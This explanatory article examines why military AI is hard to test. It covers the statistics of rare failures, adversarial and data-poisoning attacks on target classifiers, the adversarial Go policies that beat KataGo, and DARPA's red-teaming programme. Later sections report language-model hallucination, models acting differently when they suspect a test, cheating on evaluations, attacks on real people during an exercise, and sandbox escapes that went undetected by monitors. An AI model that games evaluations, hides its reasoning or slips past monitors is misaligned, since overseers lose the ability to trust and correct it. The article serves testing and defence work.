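For some military software, one failure in 10,000 uses would be far too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines what it would take to test such systems and includes nuclear-warhead arming among its examples. It considers a computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so to see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

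Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. An observer who has watched a program run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure are therefore very little evidence that the program will run for the next million without one.

Repairing each fault as it appears does not make up for limited testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command-and-control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about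 once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers have also tried redundancy. If two recognisers each mistake 1 per cent of vans for trucks, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same van only once in 10,000 times. But software errors are rarely independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. A van under a tarpaulin, for example, may fool both recognisers. The second recogniser may still help, but to show that joint errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials of the pair without a joint error, as many as they would need to show the same error rate for a single recogniser.

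Testing can still show that some weapons are safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because their users also want sophisticated technology to protect them from the enemy. With enough effort, testers can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Where the requirement is stricter, designers can avoid relying on the software alone. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants with stricter requirements needed separate protection as well.

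How much anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the view of some later writers that figures like this are a universal ceiling.

### How far can simulation make up the numbers?

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the shortage of trials, but it left other doubts, such as whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the method for judging the answers was correct. Butler and Finelli had already warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

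A simple calculation by Strigini (2025) shows how much doubt about an analysis can raise the estimated probability of failure. Suppose an analysis supports a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

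The same arithmetic applies to a million simulated engagements without a failure. If the simulator is accurate, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator omits something important and the drone's real failure rate is 1 per cent, the overall risk is again about 1 in 1,000, and another billion runs on the same simulator would not reduce it.

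Live trials would help more. A drone that fails 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 independent live trials without a failure only about one time in twenty, so that result would cut the 10 per cent doubt to about half a per cent. But if the missing effect causes a failure only once in 1,000 engagements, the failure would probably not occur in 300 trials.

GAO recommends that the Pentagon require repeated testing with digital twins, detailed computer models of particular systems. Testing with these models can reveal faults early, but they do not yet cover the crew. Helmer and colleagues say there is not yet a validated way to simulate people and machines working together.

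### Using what is known before the trials

Driverless-car developers face the same problem. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) repeats the argument that, when it is impractical to accumulate enough accident-free operation, part of the confidence in a system has to come from other evidence. Bayesian methods make this explicit by having an assessor state, before the trials, how likely the system is to be good, and then update that probability with the results.

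Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent sure, from design reviews and proofs, that the drone attacks at most one van in a million. To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, its failure rate is only just above the permitted 1 in 10,000, where a bad drone is hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the probability that it is good is about

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ).

The assessors' confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 7,500 trials, a quarter of the 30,000 that the classical method requires. But if they start out only 10 per cent sure, they need more than 51,000 trials. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for a claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. The classical method required 275 million miles without a death. A strong prior belief reduced this to 69 million, and a weak one raised it to 476 million.

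The saving depends on how good the reasons are for the initial 90 per cent. A good record on earlier projects gives limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the chance of failure is still one in seven, and even that figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Experts have been badly wrong before. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first control system was certain to destroy it.

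Bayesian methods also let assessors keep part of the evidence after a system is updated. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80 per cent sure, 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessors' strong belief in the design applied only to the old version.

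A change of surroundings has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They warn against both discarding old evidence and reusing it in full. An army that moves a drone from exercises to combat has a weaker case for reusing its evidence, because it can hardly argue that combat is no harder.

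### Learning from gradual use

Fielding a system in stages reduces the confidence needed at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for airliners. When a new type enters service, regulators need to be confident only about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass safely, the experience supports confidence in the next six months with more aircraft.

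Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly such a fleet can grow. If assessors are initially 90 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous faults, then after any period of safe operation they can be about 94 per cent sure that the next five times as much operation will also be safe. A growing fleet completes that further operation sooner. When vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its past level in √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one safe year, the 94 per cent confidence therefore covers roughly another year and a half. If a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, the period covered falls at once from 7.2 years to 4.5.

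The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that failures on different occasions are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. A factory vehicle may come close to meeting these conditions, but an attack drone in wartime meets few of them. Updates change its software, hundreds of new drones may arrive at once with the same model, and failures may go unnoticed when a drone returns no data.

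## What happens when the battlefield differs from the tests, or the enemy tries to deceive the system?

Even after thousands of trials, an air force knows only how its drone behaves in conditions like those it tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. It can happen by accident, such as when the first snow falls or a supplier changes a camera, or the enemy can cause it deliberately.

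### How a classifier can be wrong and still confident

Nobody gives a learned classifier a definition of a truck. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs separate the examples labelled "truck" from those labelled "van", and any feature that separates them will do. Suppose every training photograph of a military truck shows it under trees, and every photograph of a van shows it on an open road. A very simple classifier might then add up two clues:

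d = a × shape + b × background

Shape is +1 for a truck's outline and −1 for a van's. Background is +1 for trees and −1 for open road. The classifier outputs "truck" if d is positive and "van" if d is negative, and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)). The table shows the results if training sets a = 1 and b = 3.

| Photograph | Shape | Background | d | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
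| Truck under trees, as in training | +1 | +1 | 4 | Truck | 98% |
| Van on a road, as in training | −1 | −1 | −4 | Van | 98% |
| Van under trees, new | −1 | +1 | 2 | Truck | 88% |
| Truck on a road, new | +1 | −1 | −2 | Van | 88% |

With a = 3 and b = 1, the classifier would classify all four photographs correctly. But the two versions give identical results on the first two rows, so no test on photographs like the training set can distinguish them.

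The confidence figure measures how strongly the clues favour one answer over the other. It does not indicate whether the photograph resembles anything in the training set. Real networks combine millions of numbers, and the misleading clue may be one no person would notice, such as image noise from a particular camera.

### Changes of sensor, weather and camouflage

The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence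 implied 90 per cent.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the trial does not show which change made the system perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The natural remedy would be more varied data, but Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are, so developers turn to artificial images.

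Weather can have a similar effect. Katie Livingstone, writing in Air Force Times in March 2026, cites Pentagon data from 2024 on Maven, the American targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for analysts in the same weather, so part of the drop may reflect poor images. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that Maven's first algorithm reached about 80 per cent accuracy within a week of starting combat trials in the Middle East. The software and images were different, so the figures do not show a decline, but they do show that an accuracy figure means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

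*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage from the war in Ukraine in early 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

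A year later, in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps described cheap fixed-wing drones that hunt supply vehicles up to 250 kilometres away. The drones can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, although the corps' policy is that a person decides. Yet Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of its targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

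These accounts are compatible because a fuel tanker on a highway looks much like the fuel tankers in a model's training pictures, while a gun under netting does not look like the guns in them. Recognition has improved greatly for targets in the open, but at the front line the enemy tries hard to keep targets hidden.

### How an opponent can attack an AI system

Camouflage hides things from both people and machines. In an adversarial attack, an opponent exploits the way an AI system works by designing an input or changing training data to make the system fail.

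One kind of attack alters the input, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. It works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 in the classifier's score. An attacker shifts every value by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, so a score of −4 ("van" with 98 per cent confidence) becomes +1 ("truck" with 73 per cent confidence). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.05. Laboratory tests that add random noise to images can therefore miss the weakness completely.

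On a battlefield, the enemy can rarely edit a drone's video feed, but it can use a printed patch, a paint scheme or a decoy to change what the camera sees. This kind of physical attack has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

Data poisoning happens much earlier, when an opponent tampers with the examples a model learns from, perhaps in a public collection of images that a contractor later downloads. The finished model may make more mistakes in general, or it may behave normally until a particular mark in view triggers harmful behavior. Testers will not find such a mark by accident, because their own data do not contain it.

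An enemy can also copy a model and practise deceiving it. The Azov officer refused to name several of the systems in use because Russia had not yet captured any of them.

Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output, but there is much less evidence of this from outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's page on *SABER*, a programme for attacking the American military's own AI systems, researchers usually test such attacks in simulations or tidy physical surroundings, nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to fielded systems remain "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers in most demonstrations controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, advantages an enemy may lack.

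The deception seen in the war so far is cruder. Photographs that appeared in 2026 show Russian trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their green paint and even their wheels. TWZ describes this as an attempt to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. It is unclear whether the paint works. The Azov officer said Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but he was talking about nets and guards with shotguns and did not mention the paint.

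### How a superhuman Go program lost

The most thorough experiments testing AI against a determined opponent come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it.

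KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so training rewarded it for exploiting that one opponent. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not read the network's internal numbers. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first successful attack came close to exploiting a technicality in the rules. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, meaning that it played its network's first choice without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

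The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker found a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

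The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo.

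The attacking program is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacking program also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

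### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers began adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence in later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences.

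In one defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program won two of its three games against Go professionals. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

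| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% (new "gift" attack) |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
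| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was a new kind of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Almost all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer identified two of the attacks as the same ring weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the experiments. People can easily see that the variations are alike, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

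The defences helped. The 4 per cent in the table means that nine rounds of training made KataGo fairly safe, at that depth of search, from an attacker that had not followed those rounds. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the researchers always found a new attack that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing used to train the program it beat.

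### Why millions of ordinary games did not reveal the weakness

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and people had used it since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Ordinary testing estimates an average:

failure rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it)

A rare situation adds almost nothing to a system's overall failure rate, even if the system always fails in it. But an enemy looks for such situations and then makes them common.

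Suppose the drone overlooks any truck with a certain pattern of stripes, and that this pattern turns up by chance on one truck in ten million. There is a 90 per cent chance that a million trials with randomly chosen trucks would never include it. If the drone missed none of the trucks in those trials, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 3 in a million. If the enemy then discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the miss rate rises to 100 per cent. The statistics were correct, but only for trucks with the same mix of markings as those in the trials.

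Go programs should have been easier to defend against such attacks than weapons are. KataGo plays Go far better than people do, whereas image recognition systems often don't outperform people. An opponent in Go can only make legal moves, but an enemy in war can use paint, smoke, mirrors, false radio signals and civilian vehicles. The researchers also only had to defend against a known attack, which a human novice can learn to block.

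Other differences make a weapon harder to attack than a Go program. The Go attacker could play as many games as it needed against an exact copy that never changed, and an enemy could do the same only by capturing or stealing the model. The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an attack works much less well on a system it was not developed against, unless a person understands the attack and adapts it. Self-play may also leave unusual gaps, since KataGo trained only against itself, whereas an image classifier learns from pictures of the world. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

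An attack drone that camouflage defeats half the time may still be worth its price. The harm from deception depends on the mistake it causes. Missing a painted truck wastes a munition, but mistaking a bus for a truck may kill everyone on board. The Go results show that excellent performance against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a system will do against an opponent who has studied it, but they don't measure how likely a drone is to make either mistake.

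### The enemy chooses the inputs after the tests

Testers must choose their tests before a system enters service, while the enemy can wait to see the system before choosing an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents against malicious text, makes the general point that the attacker "always moves last". If developers retrain a detector on known attacks, the attacker searches again for attacks that beat the new detector. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness proofs, describes a similar cycle in research on image models. Developers learned to block single-step attacks, attackers devised multi-step ones, and a new defence blocked those until further attacks beat it.

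In a war, however, the defender can adapt in turn. The Azov officer said his side roughly knew which countermeasures Russia was preparing and already had answers to them. He also said that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months, and that the side that adapts faster will win.

Updating a system quickly conflicts with testing it carefully, because each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If the system were updated every three months, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure after each update, or 33 a day, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The enemy might change its tactics before they finished. An army under attack will probably choose the update and accept less evidence.

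### Which defences help?

Training on examples of attacks is the most common defence, and it works well against attacks that stay the same. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested it against attacks that change, using AI agents that took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot that had to reach a goal. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot. With a defence, the robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 runs. In 90 of the 120 runs, the attack was one that had succeeded without a defence, and the robot reached its goal in 11 of those 90.

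In the other 30 runs, the attacks had been harmless without the defences, but the robot failed in 16 of these runs. The defences never stopped the robot when there was no attack, so attack and defence seem to have sometimes combined to cause a failure that neither caused alone. After the defender began rejecting sensor readings that were badly wrong, the attackers also learned to avoid detection by keeping their false readings just below its threshold.

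This is a problem for any detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the simple truck classifier, a detector could have flagged the van under trees, because that combination of clues never appeared in training. It would help most against accidental shifts, such as the change of sensor in the Air Force trial. An enemy that knows roughly what a detector checks can try to make a false input look ordinary. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more deception, but it also flags more of the other unfamiliar conditions, such as smoke, dust and damaged roads. These are common in war, so a drone that aborts whenever it sees them is of little use.

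Deception is harder when a system uses several kinds of sensor. Stripes on a truck may confuse an ordinary camera, but they do not hide a hot engine from a thermal one. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test systems: a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA tells the attacking team to consider effects on more than one sensor. A second sensor helps less if one disguise fools both, or if the software, when combining their data, lets a false signal from one outweigh a correct signal from the other.

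Restricting what a system may do protects against some deception even when the system doesn't recognise it. The strongest defences in *AutoDojo* limited which sources the agent could use for the details of an action, rather than trying to detect malicious text. The military equivalent is a narrow operating envelope. For example, an air force might allow a drone to attack only on one stretch of road, during one hour, after a person has confirmed the target. The drone could not then be led to attack a vehicle in a town 50 kilometres away, however that vehicle was painted.

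Narrow tasks also make errors easier to see. Luke Cropsey, who ran the US Air Force's battle-network programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can still judge roughly what a restricted system's results should look like. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine uses AI mainly for particular functions, such as recognition, tracking and the last part of a flight, rather than for whole missions. The Azov campaign shows that such limited use can be very effective. But a road that carries only military trucks in June may carry civilian vans in August, especially if the enemy learns that the drones spare vans, so somebody has to notice the change and withdraw the approval.

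### DARPA's programme for attacking its own side's AI

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is the main American attempt to replace guesses about these attacks with measurements. DARPA announced it in March 2025 as a 24-month programme to build an exemplary red team that can combine attacks on AI with hacking, electronic warfare and physical deception. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the AI model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process.

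The plan begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles and then a similar round against drones. In each exercise, the red team attacks a working system in realistic conditions and uses the results to develop its next techniques.

By 2026 companies had contracts for this work. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work could continue into 2028. These announcements describe plans and don't report how often attacks succeed in the field.

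SABER's ground vehicles come from RACER, a DARPA programme for autonomous off-road driving without GPS or prepared maps. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, DARPA said in January 2026 that RACER had completed its final operational tests and was ready to move to military units. Bastian had earlier told SIGNAL Media that such vehicles needed thorough red-team testing before the Army deployed them.

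## Do the same tests work for large language models?

Road trials and red teams suit a machine that does one job, but a language model in a headquarters may translate an intercepted call and rank targets on the same day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

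### Why there is no answer key

Suppose a staff officer asks a model to summarise 40 reports about a bridge that the army may attack. One report mentions that a school bus crosses the bridge at eight each morning. If the summary leaves out the bus, every sentence in it can be accurate, yet the commander could order an attack that kills the children. Whether the omission is an error depends on what the commander is about to decide, and nobody can list in advance every detail that might matter. Testers therefore cannot mark a summary as they would mark the label "van" or "truck".

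Testers have to ask people who understand the decision to judge whether a model's plan failed. If an experienced officer needs two hours to judge one plan, the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of that officer's working time. Another officer might disagree about which plans had failed.

Skill at difficult tasks does not guarantee good judgement about what matters. METR (2026), an American group that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software problems that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information to put first.

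The inputs are hard to bound as well. If a request has 20 places where the officer could use either of two equivalent words, it has 2²⁰ possible wordings, more than a million, and the model may not treat them alike. Testers can try a sample of paraphrases and check that the answer stays the same, much as they rotate a photograph to test a classifier. This works when the answer is a map reference, but it is less useful for plans, because two different plans can both be good. Many systems also choose each word partly at random, so even an identical request can produce a different plan.

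The model itself also changes. Kane and Chaudhry consider it obsolete to test a generative model once and use it indefinitely, because such models do many tasks and change constantly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol third on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new version scored two points higher overall but 14 points lower on a question-answering test for coding, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. An army that upgraded based on the overall score would have missed this tendency to omit facts, the change most relevant to its summaries.

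### How often do leading models guess?

In intelligence work, it is very important that a model admits when it does not know something. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In November 2026, it put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

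A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are wrong. Let a be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and h the hallucination rate. The share of its answers that are wrong is then

h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a)).

The table applies this formula to a model with a hallucination rate of 59 per cent and three hypothetical levels of knowledge.

| Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong guesses | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
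|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 70 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 20% |
| 50 | 29.5 | 20.5 | 37% |

The same tendency to guess does more damage on subjects that the model's training data covers poorly. A commercial model's training data probably includes a great deal about the history of a bridge and nothing about who crossed it last night. Software such as Maven can supply recent reports with the question, which may reduce guessing, but a test of general knowledge does not measure by how much.

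Kane and Chaudhry cite another benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. An officer who mistypes the number of an enemy brigade might therefore receive a fluent description of a brigade that does not exist. HalluLens dates from 2025, so these figures describe older models.

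Public rankings penalise guessing only lightly. In the main index of Artificial Analysis, avoiding false answers counts for 5 per cent of the score. The rest covers office work, coding, science, reasoning and factual accuracy, so a model that guesses so often can still rank second in the world. None of these categories reproduces the conditions of a headquarters at war. A public benchmark cannot contain current classified intelligence, and its questions do not include false reports that an enemy has planted or radio calls that break off halfway.

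Errors also accumulate when one model's output becomes the next one's input. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Israel's use of commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic. If transcription, translation, summary and matching to a named person are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four steps are right only about 81 per cent of the time.

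### When a model suspects a test

A truck classifier can tell a test range from a battlefield only by differences in the images. A language model can pick up other clues, such as a scenario that is too tidy or a temptation that is too obvious. Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use.

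The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, published its latest findings on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated during 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test.

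That figure counts the runs in which the model raised the question of whether it was in a test. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then acted differently. It also does not measure how well the model can tell tests from real work, since the model might raise the question just as often while helping a paying customer.

Even so, in the worst case, the thought of a test makes the model behave better, and a clean test would then be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without a harmful act, and the thought of a test occurs in 288 of them. Only the other 12 runs would show how it behaves without that thought, so the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate in use would be 22 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

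*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal states. The audits found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

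A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to reveal a difference, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

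An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate greatly, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

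Military testers may therefore need to do more than hide the word "test". Suppose they order a model to add a hospital to a target list to see whether it objects. The model may comply if it interprets the exercise as a test of obedience, or refuse if it interprets it as a test of whether it follows the law. Neither response would reliably predict what the model would do in a real operations room.

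A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cyber exercise at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Armed forces design their exercises to resemble operations, which could make this mistake more likely.

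Tests of large language models are sometimes unreliable. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the testing company Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability tests. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks.

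### Can monitors catch what the tests miss?

If tests are an uncertain guide to a model's behaviour, an armed force can monitor it in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that look for mistakes and unauthorised actions and can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the first model's actions, the reasoning text the first model writes while planning, or both.

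The reasoning text that models write is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can work without written steps on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes to solve, whereas earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. When a model can do more of its planning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

Monitors that see only a model's actions can also fail. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of the total. The version AISI tested was following instructions and had its safeguards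 switched off, so the result does not show how often a model would try this unprompted. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the weakening came faster than they expected.

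### The dispute over commercial safety tests

Much of the existing evidence about language models comes from their developers, and experts disagree about how much of it an armed force may use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a system's safety can be assessed only for a particular use. They therefore reject general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit to find targets or support a commander. Aviation regulators similarly certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and no certificate exists for vehicles in general.

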